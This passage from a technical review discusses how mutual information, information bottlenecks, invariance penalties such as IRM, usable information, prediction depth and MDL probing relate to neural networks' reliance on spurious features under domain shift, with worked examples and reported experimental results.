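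Suppose an input x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a unit outputs z = x/2. Knowing z to k binary places gives x to about k places, so an exact z gives infinitely many bits about x. The same is true if the unit multiplies x by any other nonzero number. Measuring the information over a finite dataset doesn't help either. If a layer gives each of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images a different pattern of activations, the pattern identifies the image, which amounts to log₂ 4795 = 12.2 bits. The result is the same for every such layer, before and after training.

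Some studies obtained finite estimates by dividing the activations into bins. Suppose activations spread evenly from 0 to 1 fill 16 bins, which gives 4 bits. If the network multiplies them all by a quarter, they fill four bins, which gives 2 bits. No information is lost, since multiplying by four would recover the original values. The estimate falls because the activations are closer together relative to the bin width, a geometric change that may still be worth measuring.

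Noise makes the mutual information finite, but its value then depends on the noise variance. A Gaussian activation with variance 1 carries 3.3 bits if the noise has variance 0.01, and 6.6 bits if the noise has variance 0.0001. The value therefore describes the network only if the noise is part of the network, rather than added by the analyst to get a finite value.

Adilova and colleagues trained networks with built-in noise. Some used a conditional entropy bottleneck, which learns how much noise to add to each input's representation, and others used Gaussian dropout, which multiplies activations by random factors. For the dropout networks, they proved that I(x;z), the mutual information between input and representation, is finite with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, extending an earlier proof for another common type of activation function. They then compared mutual information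 with how tightly each class's representations cluster, in about 500 models on five datasets.

In Adilova and colleagues' experiments, networks with lower mutual information tended to have looser clusters, whereas earlier work had suggested that low mutual information goes with tight clusters. The rank correlation between mutual information and looseness was −0.75 on the training data of the bottleneck networks and −0.46 for the dropout networks. One explanation is that mutual information can be low either because the clusters are tight or because heavy noise blurs them. The sign of the correlation also varied across three dropout configurations, with values of −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37. Adilova and colleagues suggest that how well the networks generalise may affect both mutual information and looseness, but leave this for future work.

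In the bottleneck networks, higher mutual information also went with higher test accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect if compression caused good generalisation. This is partly because the experiment varied the weight that trades accuracy against compression, and some of the networks had clearly compressed too much. The test data came from the training domain, so the study gives no direct evidence about domain shift, but it does show that clustering is not a safe substitute for measuring I(x;z).

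Mutual information is hard to estimate even when it is finite. *MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing estimators perform poorly with many dimensions, few samples, complicated distributions or high mutual information. All four conditions are common in neural networks. The paper's estimator is a neural network trained on 625,000 synthetic distributions with known mutual information. It needs about half as many samples as the next best method, but the paper focuses on variables with 2 to 32 dimensions, while the dropout representations that Adilova and colleagues measured had 128 or 512. A ranking of networks by I(x;z) may therefore depend partly on the estimator used.

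### Where the error in a new domain comes from

Even a perfect measurement of I(x;z) would show only how much information a network keeps. Federici and colleagues work out which information the network should discard.

Let t be 1 for examples from the training domain and 0 for examples from the new one. The size of the shift is I(xy;t), the number of bits that an input and its label together reveal about which domain they came from. It is the sum of covariate shift and concept shift, in that order:

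I(xy;t) = I(x;t) + I(y;t|x).

In the two-feature model, suppose C and S mismatch in 5% of training examples and 95% of new-domain examples, and the two domains have equal weight. Whether C and S match then strongly indicates the domain, and I(x;t) is 0.714 bits. Concept shift is 0 because C determines the label in both domains.

If the network keeps only S, I(z;t) is 0 because S is 0 half the time in both domains, but the latent concept shift, I(y;t|z), is 0.714 bits. Discarding C turns a harmless change in the inputs into an equally large change in the relation between S and the label, which the network now relies on. If the network keeps only C, both terms are 0. Latent concept shift therefore distinguishes S from C, but computing it requires labels from the new domain.

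Concept shift also sets a minimum for the error, measured as before by KL divergence. If α is the share of examples that come from the rarer domain, then

training error + test error ≥ I(y;t|x) / (1 − α).

The reason is that one set of predictions cannot match two different sets of true probabilities. The best compromise is to predict the average over both domains, and I(y;t|x) is the average error per domain that remains. For predictions based only on S, the minimum total error is 2 × 0.714 = 1.43 bits. Always predicting 50% achieves this, with an error of 0.714 bits in each domain. The network that fits the training domain perfectly has a total error of 3.82 bits, as calculated earlier.

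The next step is to split the test error of a network that first encodes x as z and then classifies z:

test error ≤ I₀(x;y|z) + D(p₀(y|z) ‖ q(y|z)).

The subscript 0 refers to the new domain, q is the network's prediction, and the two sides are equal if the encoder is deterministic. The information loss, I₀(x;y|z), is the information x adds about the label in the new domain once z is known. The other term, the latent test error, measures how wrong the network's probabilities are given z. For the network that reads only S, the information loss is 0.29 bits and the latent test error is 3.82 bits, which add up to the cross-entropy of 4.11 bits calculated earlier. Most of the error comes from applying the relationship between S and the label that the network learned in training, which no longer holds in the new domain.

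Latent concept shift limits this larger term. For any value of z that occurs in both domains,

JS(p₀(y|z), q(y|z)) ≤ (√(I(y;t|z)/2α) + √(D₁/2))².

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and always finite variant of KL divergence, and D₁ is the network's latent error in the training domain. If the network fits the training domain and there is no latent concept shift, the right-hand side is 0 and the network's probabilities are also correct in the new domain. For the network that reads only S, the formula gives 0.714 bits, which equals the true divergence. The formula gives no guarantee for values of z that never occurred in training.

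This explains why discarding information can be necessary without being sufficient. In the two-feature model, a network can safely keep everything because C is perfect. That isn't safe in Colored MNIST, the standard test for these methods, which has the same proportions as the earlier coloured digits whose shape is stable. Shape is right 75% of the time in every domain. Colour is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains but only 10% in the test domain. Concept shift given both features is 0.32 bits, so a network that keeps everything and fits the training domains must make errors in the test domain. Discarding colour reduces concept shift to 0, while discarding shape raises it to 0.41 bits. The bottleneck penalises a bit of colour and a bit of shape equally, so its penalty does not favour discarding colour.

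### Four penalties

Federici and colleagues compare the bottleneck with three alternatives that use a domain label e, such as the hospital a scan came from. Each method minimises the training error plus λ times a penalty.

| Criterion | Penalty | What it requires | Method that approximates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | I(x;z) | z stores little about the input | Variational information bottleneck |
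| Independence | I(e;z) | z has the same distribution in every domain | Domain-adversarial network |
| Sufficiency | I(y;e\|z) | The same z implies the same label probabilities in every domain | Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) |
| Separation | I(e;z\|y) | Each class has the same distribution of z in every domain | Conditional domain-adversarial network |

Testing whether a feature is independent of the domain doesn't involve the label, so independence is a poor guide to whether the feature predicts the label reliably. In the two-feature model, S is 0 half the time in every domain, so it is independent of the domain. Enforcing independence can even increase latent concept shift, and it may remove the features that would show that an input comes from an unfamiliar domain.

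Sufficiency removes latent concept shift if only the domain label e and chance determine which examples end up in training, because then I(y;t|z) ≤ I(y;e|z), and sufficiency makes the right-hand side zero. Separation has a similar guarantee when selection also depends on the label y: I(y;t|z) ≤ I(y;t) + I(e;z|y). The extra term, I(y;t), measures the change in label frequencies, which one can correct for if the frequencies in the new domain are known.

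These guarantees have an important catch. The quantities on the right are averages over all domains, including the new one, whereas a training penalty can use only the training domains. Suppose there are two equally common training domains in which S disagrees with the label 10% and 20% of the time. Pooled together, they have a disagreement rate of 15%, and

I(y;e|S) = H(15%) − ½[H(10%) + H(20%)] = 0.610 − 0.595 = 0.014 bits.

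For C the penalty is 0, so the measure ranks the features correctly without any data from the new domain. But the penalty for S is small. S carries 27 times as much information about the label in these domains, 0.39 bits. With 100 labelled examples, random variation would give a noisy but perfectly stable feature an estimated penalty of about 0.014 bits on average. The size of the penalty in training is also a weak predictor of the size of the later shift, which could be a small drift or a complete reversal.

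The weight λ also has to be large. In Colored MNIST, where shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time, keeping colour as well as shape adds 0.30 bits of information about the label and raises the penalty by 0.012 bits. Dropping colour is better only if λ exceeds about 24. A researcher who picks λ by accuracy in the training domain would therefore tend to choose too low a value.

If the two training domains have the same disagreement rate, I(y;e|S) is exactly 0 and no value of λ will help. Federici and colleagues illustrate this with cows and camels photographed in several locations. If every training location has cows only on grass and camels only on sand, the background is as predictive as the animal and as stable across locations. Adding more such locations doesn't change this. Domain labels are useful only when the spurious relation varies between the labelled domains.

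### Which criterion works on Colored MNIST?

Federici and colleagues made two variants of Colored MNIST to find out when each criterion works. In d-CMNIST, digits from 0 to 4 make up 60% of one training domain and 20% of the other. In y-CMNIST, the label 0 makes up 60% and 20% instead. All three datasets have the same reversal of colour in the test domain.

| Dataset | What changes besides colour | What stays the same for shape | Criteria that work |
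|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | Nothing | Both p(label given shape) and p(shape given label) | Sufficiency, separation |
| d-CMNIST | How common each digit is | p(label given shape) | Sufficiency |
| y-CMNIST | How common each label is | p(shape given label) | Separation |

In y-CMNIST, a digit from 5 to 9 implies label 1 with a probability of 67% in one training domain and 92% in the other, only because label 1 is more frequent in the second. For the same reason, a positive medical test is more likely to be right when the disease is more common. Sufficiency penalises this change even though the probability of each digit given the label stays the same. No representation of these images can satisfy sufficiency. In d-CMNIST, separation penalises shape instead, because an image with label 1 shows a digit from 5 to 9 with a probability of 67% in one domain and 92% in the other.

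An identity connects the three criteria that use domain labels:

I(e;z|y) + I(e;y) = I(y;e|z) + I(e;z).

When each label is equally common in all domains, I(e;y) is 0 and separation is equivalent to sufficiency plus independence. When label frequencies differ across domains, no representation can satisfy both sufficiency and independence. Choosing the right criterion therefore requires knowing how the domains differ.

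Neither independence nor the bottleneck solves any of the three datasets. Which feature a network discards first as the bottleneck tightens (colour, shape or handwriting style) depends on its architecture. On d-CMNIST, separation and independence do no better than this blind compression.

### Why invariant risk minimisation fell short

The results in the table come from optimising each criterion directly. This is possible because only the colour and the digit matter, which makes 20 combinations, so one can calculate every mutual information exactly. Federici and colleagues also trained networks on the pictures with methods that approximate each criterion. Most of these networks behaved roughly as the theory predicts on the original dataset, but on d-CMNIST, IRM ended up far from the optimum, even though sufficiency is the right criterion there.

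Checking exactly whether one classifier is optimal in every training domain is impractical. The usual version of IRM therefore multiplies the network's output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the squared slope of each domain's loss with respect to w. If the slope is 0, slightly rescaling the output would not reduce that domain's loss.

Federici and colleagues give two likely reasons for the failure. One is that a slope of 0 is necessary for sufficiency but doesn't guarantee it. Each domain has only one slope, so overconfidence at some values of z can cancel underconfidence at others. The other is that the slope quickly shrinks towards 0 as λ increases, which leaves almost nothing to guide the encoder. Larger batches made the slope less noisy but no larger.

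The conditional domain-adversarial network had similar trouble on y-CMNIST, where separation is the right criterion. It trains a second network to predict the domain from z and the label, and trains the encoder to prevent this. The result depended heavily on how thoroughly the second network was trained between encoder updates. Using 64 updates of the second network per encoder update made training more stable but slower. A poor result from one of these methods is therefore weak evidence against the criterion behind it.

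### Combining invariance with a bottleneck

Better optimisation would not fix every failure of IRM. Ahuja and colleagues study the case where the stable features contain all the information the input has about the label, as when people label photographs by looking only at the animal. In the two-feature model, a linear classifier that adds C and S but gives C more weight makes no errors in any training domain, because C always outweighs S. If the loss counts only errors, this classifier meets IRM's condition, however many training domains there are. But it still uses S, and if S takes a much larger value in the new domain than it ever did in training, S will outweigh C.

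A bottleneck removes this weakness. Among the predictors that meet IRM's condition and have low enough training error, Ahuja and colleagues choose the one whose output has the lowest entropy. Since C already determines the label, any weight on S adds entropy without improving accuracy, so the chosen predictor puts no weight on S. They prove that in this case the bottleneck works even without IRM's condition.

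The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the features combine linearly and that a gap separates the two classes along the stable features. It also assumes that the spurious features in training are a linear function of the stable ones plus bounded random noise, and that the values of the stable features in the new domain occurred in training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that without this last condition no algorithm can guarantee success, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well but classify other points differently.

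When the stable features leave part of the label unexplained and a spurious feature S helps to predict the rest, the bottleneck alone fails. It keeps S because S improves prediction enough to justify the extra information stored, so IRM's condition is needed to exclude it. For this case, the main theorem covers linear regression and requires more than twice as many training domains as input dimensions. The domains must also differ from one another in a suitable way. A two-colour image of 28 by 28 pixels has 1,568 dimensions, so the theorem would require more than 3,136 domains. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

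Ahuja and colleagues recommend using both constraints when nobody knows which case applies, because only that option has a guarantee in both cases. The table shows accuracy in the new domain.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | IRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, shape determines the label | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, noisy labels | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
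| Terra Incognita, wildlife photographs | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO, photographs of objects | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results on the two digit datasets match the theory well. The bottleneck helps where shape determines the label, and IRM helps where it doesn't. The bottleneck's 50.2% accuracy on the noisy digits is no better than guessing between the two classes, though it is much higher than the accuracy of ordinary training. On the photographs, the bottleneck alone beat the combination, which Ahuja and colleagues attribute to imperfect tuning on COCO. In a synthetic test where the stable features determine the label, the combination made no errors with three training domains but had a 43% error rate with six, compared with 2% for the bottleneck alone.

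The penalty in these experiments was the variance of the networks' representations, so the results don't show that lower mutual information improves reliability. Low variance does limit entropy, because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. But a network can cut the variance to a quarter without losing any information, by halving all its activations and doubling the weights of the next layer. The results are evidence that the penalty is useful in training, but only indirect evidence for the information-theoretic explanation of it.

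### When the training inputs cover every case

There is also a positive result for compression without domain labels. A sufficient statistic of x keeps everything that x reveals about y, and a minimal one keeps nothing else. An ideal bottleneck would find a minimal sufficient statistic, because it keeps all the available information about the label at the lowest possible I(x;z). In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021; not the team behind the coding-rate theorems) ask whether the minimal sufficient statistic of the training domain is still the right one in an ideal domain, where spurious factors are unrelated to the label.

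They prove that it is, provided that the shift is pure covariate shift and every input that can occur in the ideal domain can also occur in training. The two-feature model meets both conditions whenever C and S sometimes mismatch. All four combinations of C and S then occur, and C is the minimal sufficient statistic both before and after a reversal. Without mismatches, the second condition fails, and C and S are interchangeable again. More generally, Zhou, Ma and colleagues show that incomplete coverage can make the statistic include spurious features or miss stable ones.

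Real datasets do not cover every possible image, as they acknowledge. The theorem also concerns the exact statistic, which a trained network will at best approximate. As with the coding-rate objective, a representation that is nearly optimal in training can still keep only S.

The same paper shows that the choice of groups also matters. Suppose a spurious feature S should be unrelated to the label. In group 1, the label is always 1 when S is 1, and is 0 or 1 equally often when S is 0. In group 2, the label is always 0 when S is 0, and is 0 or 1 equally often when S is 1. Group DRO cannot remove the association between S and the label because it can only reweight whole groups, and in any mixture of the two, label 1 is 50 percentage points more likely when S is 1 than when S is 0. Zhou, Ma and colleagues therefore also reweight individual examples within groups.

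Although these groups are useless for reweighting, they would still be useful for detecting the problem by measuring sufficiency, because the probability of the label given S differs between them. If the groups are the same size, I(y;e|S) is 0.31 bits, more than 20 times the value in the earlier example.

### A narrow layer is not the same as low mutual information

Engineers also use "bottleneck" for a layer with few units. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested such a layer on six dynamical systems, including the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. Each system has three underlying variables, which they rotated at random into ten noisy inputs. They trained the network to predict the next step on some of the systems, then tested it on new rotations of those systems and on systems not used in training.

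The network had a fixed recurrent part, a trained bottleneck layer and a linear output. It handled both kinds of new data with the bottleneck layer, whereas without that layer it learned the training data but failed on the new data. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the bottleneck is necessary for generalisation in this task.

The experiment gives less support to compression than this suggests. The bottleneck layer was the only part of the network that backpropagation trained, so removing it also removed all the learned features. A fairer comparison would replace it with an equally trainable layer that isn't narrow. The loss on new data fell as the bottleneck became wider and was lowest at ten units, the number of inputs. The activations did stay close to a three-dimensional space, so the network had found the simple structure behind the data without a layer narrower than the input.

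You also can't tell how much information a layer carries from its width. A single noiseless unit with continuous values can carry an unlimited number of bits about the input, while a thousand very noisy units may carry only a few.

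## Does it help to count only the information a network can use?

Mutual information counts everything a unit carries about the input, as if the next layer had unlimited computing power to extract it. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed counting only what a specified family of predictors, V, can extract. They call this V-information, and later papers also call it usable information.

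V could be all linear classifiers, or every network that fine-tuning can produce from a given language model. Each predictor f in V gives a probability for each label, based either on an input x or on a blank input ∅. The usable information that X contains about Y is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) over predictors f in V, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y). Both are cross-entropies, so usable information is the number of bits by which seeing the input lowers the best achievable loss. Usable information can't be negative, because V has to include predictors that ignore the input. It equals mutual information if V contains every possible function.

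Usable information is also easier to estimate. Researchers train one network with the inputs and another with blanks in their place, then compare the networks' losses on held-out examples. Xu and colleagues prove that if V isn't too complex, the error of such an estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, even for inputs with many dimensions, where estimators of mutual information perform poorly. But the guarantee only covers the distribution the sample came from, not a new domain.

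### Why decrypting a text adds usable information

Processing X cannot increase its mutual information with Y, a result known as the data processing inequality, I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, because anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a language model can predict the topic from the plain text and can do almost nothing with the encrypted version, so decryption raises the usable information from about zero to a substantial amount. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects that decryption creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. That seems the better description, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which decryption does not increase.

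A network's layers can make information usable, as decryption does. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two stable features is present, as in a noiseless version of the example from Ahuja and colleagues. The two features together determine the label, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it. A linear classifier can't do better than guessing from them, so the information it can use is 0. If a layer computes whether the features differ, a linear classifier can use the full 1 bit from that layer's output.

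If we add a spurious feature that matches the label 95% of the time, it gives a linear classifier 0.71 bits of usable information. The stable pair has more mutual information with the label than this feature does, but less linearly usable information. In this example, usable information is better than mutual information for predicting which feature a limited network will rely on, but worse for predicting which feature will stay reliable.

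### Refitting hides the failure

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined a version for single examples, pointwise V-information:

PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y).

Here g is the best predictor in V without the input, g′ is the best one with it, and y is the true label. The average PVI over the distribution is the usable information.

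If the predictors in the two-feature model read only S, and S disagrees with the label 5% of the time in training, then g gives each label a probability of 50%, and g′ gives 95% to the label that S indicates. An example where S is right has a PVI of 1 + log₂ 0.95 = 0.93 bits, and one where S is wrong has a PVI of 1 + log₂ 0.05 = −3.32 bits. In the new domain, where S is wrong 95% of the time, the average PVI depends on which predictor one uses.

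| Domain | Predictor | Average PVI for S |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitted to the training domain | 0.714 bits |
| New | Refitted to the new domain | 0.714 bits |
| New | Kept from training | −3.11 bits |

Only the predictor kept from training shows the failure. Strictly speaking, its value of −3.11 bits isn't usable information, which can't be negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the definition assumes the predictors are fitted and evaluated on the same distribution, so following it in the new domain means refitting them. The figure also adds nothing new, since it is the label's entropy of 1 bit minus the cross-entropy of 4.11 bits calculated earlier. Computing it requires labels from the new domain, and anyone who has those could simply look at the test loss.

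The same problem prevents PVI from flagging individual wrong answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that, on three language datasets, the examples BERT got right had a mean PVI 2.5 to 3.0 bits higher than those it got wrong. But calculating PVI requires the true label, and a high probability on that label also makes the answer correct. PVI is more useful for finding mistakes in a labelled dataset, since some of the examples with the lowest values were mislabelled.

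Refitting is reasonable for other purposes, such as measuring a change in the data. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) measured how much product listings on the online marketplace Etsy reveal about whether an AI agent would select the product. They fitted separate models to listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found 0.143 bits more usable information in the later listings. But refitting would hide a reversal here too, such as agents now rejecting products for wording that used to attract them.

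Usable information can also help to audit a suspected feature, by removing everything else from the input and measuring how much usable information about the label remains. When Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for a popular hate-speech dataset, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information about the label that BERT could use. A network trained on that data could do well by checking for those words, but it might then make errors on text where people quote or reclaim them. However, someone has to suspect the words first, and the measurement doesn't show in which new domains relying on them will cause errors.

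### Easy features and prediction depth

If networks prefer the most usable feature, a spurious feature should do harm only when it is easier to learn than the stable one. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, tested this with images made of two pictures, one above the other. In training, either half alone determined the label. They then blanked out the top half, which served as the spurious feature, to see whether the network had learned to use the bottom.

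They measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles. At each layer k, one finds the training images whose activations are closest to those of the new image (29 of them in this study) and lets their labels decide a prediction f_k(x). The depth is

PD(x) = min{k : f_k(x) = f_i(x) for all i > k}.

For example, if the eight layers of a network give "landbird, waterbird, landbird" and then "waterbird" five times, the depth is 4. The table shows the mean depth for each kind of picture and the network's accuracy when the spurious half is blanked out.

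| Stable half (mean depth) | Spurious half (mean depth) | Accuracy on stable half alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters, one class with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

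With both halves visible, accuracy was at least 98.9% in every case, so it didn't indicate which networks would fail. The network used the stable half when that half was easier, and did no better than guessing when the spurious half was clearly easier. In the last row, where the depths are close, the result varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

Murali and colleagues then measured usable information directly. They used Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes, and added a white patch to each image whose position indicated the class. The mean depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06, and the uncertainty that remained about the label given the image, H_V(Y|X), fell from 0.0585 to 0.0024. The patch didn't change the label frequencies, so usable information rose by as much as H_V(Y|X) fell. The network trained on patched images classified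 about 8% of the original images correctly, compared with 98% for a network trained without patches.

They found the same pattern in real chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and many patients with the condition already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat it. The mean depth was 53 layers and the remaining uncertainty 0.117 when all the sick patients had drains, compared with 75 layers and 0.232 when none did. The network ranked a random sick patient above a random healthy one 94% of the time if the sick patients had drains, but only 74% of the time if they didn't. This limits its usefulness, because doctors have already treated the patients with drains.

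Murali and colleagues propose using prediction depth, the layer at which the network's prediction for an image settles, as a warning sign. They plot how many training images settle at each layer and treat a peak in the early layers as suspicious, especially if the task is hard for people. They then use a method such as Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that influence a prediction, to see what those layers respond to. For the X-rays, it highlighted drains and irrelevant artefacts. The peaks appeared within the first two passes through the training data, so checking for them could avoid a long training run. In another test, where the training images showed cows mostly on grass and birds mostly on water, the network had an early peak and was 59.9% accurate when the backgrounds were reversed. Training on a balanced mixture moved the peak to later layers and raised the accuracy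 to 80.2%.

But the digits in the domino table show that this warning can't distinguish spurious features from stable ones. Their mean depth is 2.2 in both roles, though relying on them made the network fail when they were paired with clothing and was correct when they were paired with photographs. An early peak shows that the network has found something easy, so interpreting it requires independent knowledge of how hard the task should be. A doctor can say that collapsed lungs are hard to spot, but for a new kind of data there may be no expert who can judge the difficulty.

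A rise in usable information is not a reliable sign of trouble under domain shift, because adding an easy-to-use and perfectly stable feature would raise it too. Measuring the rise also requires data with and without the feature, so the feature must already have been identified.

### Probing by description length

Usable information depends on the best predictor in the family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find it. But a network has limited training data, so it may rely on a feature that takes few examples to learn over one that takes many. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, includes this difficulty in the measurement. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, and measure how many bits it takes to send the property's values to someone who already has the activations,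 rather than reporting the probe's final accuracy.

For a property with two values, the sender transmits a first block of n₁ labels at 1 bit each. Both sides train a classifier p₁ on this block and use its probabilities to encode the second block, then train p₂ on both blocks to encode the third, and so on. The total is

MDL = n₁ − log₂ p₁(block 2) − log₂ p₂(block 3) − …

MDL stands for minimum description length. Suppose there are 1,000 images, and a classifier learns to recognise the background after 10 labels but needs 500 to recognise the bird. If labels cost 1 bit each until then and almost nothing afterwards, the background costs about 10 bits and the bird about 500. Two ordinary probes would both end up with perfect accuracy, which would hide the difference. (Here the description length is that of one property's labels. Measuring a whole network's description length is a separate idea.)

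Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used this to explain why a language model would rely on a poor feature when it has a good one. Probes show that BERT represents who did what to whom in a sentence. But after fine-tuning to decide whether one sentence follows from another, it predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words.

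They hypothesize that the choice depends on two quantities. One is relative extractability, MDL(s)/MDL(t), which is the description length of the spurious feature divided by that of the target feature, the one that determines the label. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract. The other is the proportion of training examples that have the spurious feature without the target, and so are evidence against relying on the spurious feature. In Waterbirds, if we take water as the spurious feature and waterbirds as the target, these are the 184 landbirds on water, or 3.8% of the training images.

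The first experiment used a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was 1.26, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples to the spurious feature. When the target was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept failing even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples.

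They then fine-tuned five language models to judge whether sentences are grammatical, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. They tested seven proportions of counterexamples, from 0% to 50%, and for each pair found the smallest at which the model reached a near-perfect score. The table shows the rank correlation of relative extractability with this proportion. It also shows the correlation with the average test score, which Lovering and colleagues report in a later summary of the work.

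| Model | With evidence needed | With average test score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | 0.14 |

The signs differ because an easier target requires less evidence but produces higher scores. For the four pretrained transformers, the ratio predicts well by either measure, though the models rank differently on each. The weak result of 0.14 comes from the oldest kind of model, which failed to learn many of the targets even in isolation.

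When the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, models learned to use it even if the two always occurred together in training. Although the training data can't distinguish C from S in this case, the measure still predicts which one the model will use, because it draws on what pretraining has made easy for the model as well as on the training labels. This is progress on auditing, but to calculate the ratio, Lovering and colleagues needed examples with the spurious feature alone, with both features and with neither, and had to know which feature was which.

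The result is also less surprising than it may sound, because Lovering and colleagues measured description length while training the whole model, rather than only a small probe on top. In effect, they measured how quickly the model learns each feature separately, then used that to predict which it would learn when both were available. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that extractability causes the model's preference. One could test this by making a feature easier to extract through extra training and checking whether the model then prefers it.

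*MultiContrievers* (2024) cites an earlier finding that the extractability of gender in language models predicts gender bias in two tasks, including guessing occupations from biographies. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used the same kind of probing and found that debiasing made biases easier to extract. If debiasing also reduces a model's reliance on a bias, as intended, a bias can be easy to extract after training even though the model relies on it less. Extractability before fine-tuning therefore seems a better guide to reliance than extractability afterwards. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that it isn't obvious how to apply this idea when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

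### Does it hold for reinforcement learning?

Many language models are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, where they learn from a reward rather than from correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in this setting. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt contained the target feature and negatively if it didn't. Across six tasks, the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) ranged from 0.19 to 5.64.

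On the tasks with the easiest targets, the model needed no counterexamples in training to earn a high reward on prompts that contained only the spurious feature. At a ratio of 0.65, it needed 1% of the training prompts to be counterexamples, and at 0.57 it needed 5%. At 0.19, where the target was whether the number of spaces was even, it needed 50%. It also began to fail there on prompts containing both features, possibly because it had learned to write negative reviews regardless of the prompt.

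The order fits the hypothesis perfectly, but there are only six tasks. Cruz and colleagues report statistically significant correlations without giving a coefficient, and they left out runs in which training hadn't converged to a good policy. Results were mixed on prompts that contained only the target, a kind of prompt that never occurred in training. For most of the harder targets, the model had learned not to rely on the spurious feature but hadn't learned to use the target by itself. So evidence against one feature doesn't guarantee that the network will use the right alternative.

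### What a linear classifier can exploit

Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, object more broadly to mutual information. Copying the input unchanged is the easiest way to maximise the information a representation has about the label. They argue that the main purpose of a representation is to put information into a format that a simple classifier can use, and that mutual information doesn't measure how well it does this.

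They therefore define information by what a linear classifier can do with it. For a representation Φ and a distribution P, let

C_P(Φ) = min_w E_P[ℓ(w·Φ(x), y)],

the lowest average loss ℓ that any set of weights w achieves. Φ₁ contains information that Φ₂ lacks if adding Φ₁ to Φ₂ lowers this loss. The two carry equivalent information if each does as well as both together. With log loss, C_P(Φ) is simply H_V(Y|Φ(x)) for the family of linear classifiers.

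Whether two representations are equivalent therefore depends on the domain. If S and C always match in training, they are equivalent there, but not in a new domain where they disagree half the time. If they always disagree in the new domain, they are equivalent again, because this definition, like the definition of usable information, allows refitting there.

Zhang and Bottou use this to argue against discarding features that seem redundant in training. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds and joined their representations. The joined representation was less than three points more accurate on ImageNet than a single network, at 78.4% against 75.6%. With linear classifiers fitted to recognise plant and animal species in another dataset, the gain was nearly 12 points, from 37.9% to 49.7%. A single network with more parameters than the ten copies combined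 reached only 38.7% on the species task, so size doesn't explain the gain.

That experiment used labels from the new task, so it shows which features are available, not whether predictions stay correct. Their test on Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, comes closer to measuring that. When all settings were chosen using only the training hospitals, ordinary training averaged 66.6% accuracy at a new hospital, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over five runs. Starting from the joined representations of 20 networks raised the average to 76.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Here, keeping more features improved reliability without the user having to know which ones were spurious.

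They also found that regularisation can have the opposite effect. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised accuracy on the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when a linear classifier reused the representation for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, weight decay cut its accuracy from 49.7% to 29.2%. Compression could cause a similar problem, since a feature that adds nothing in training may be needed in a new domain.

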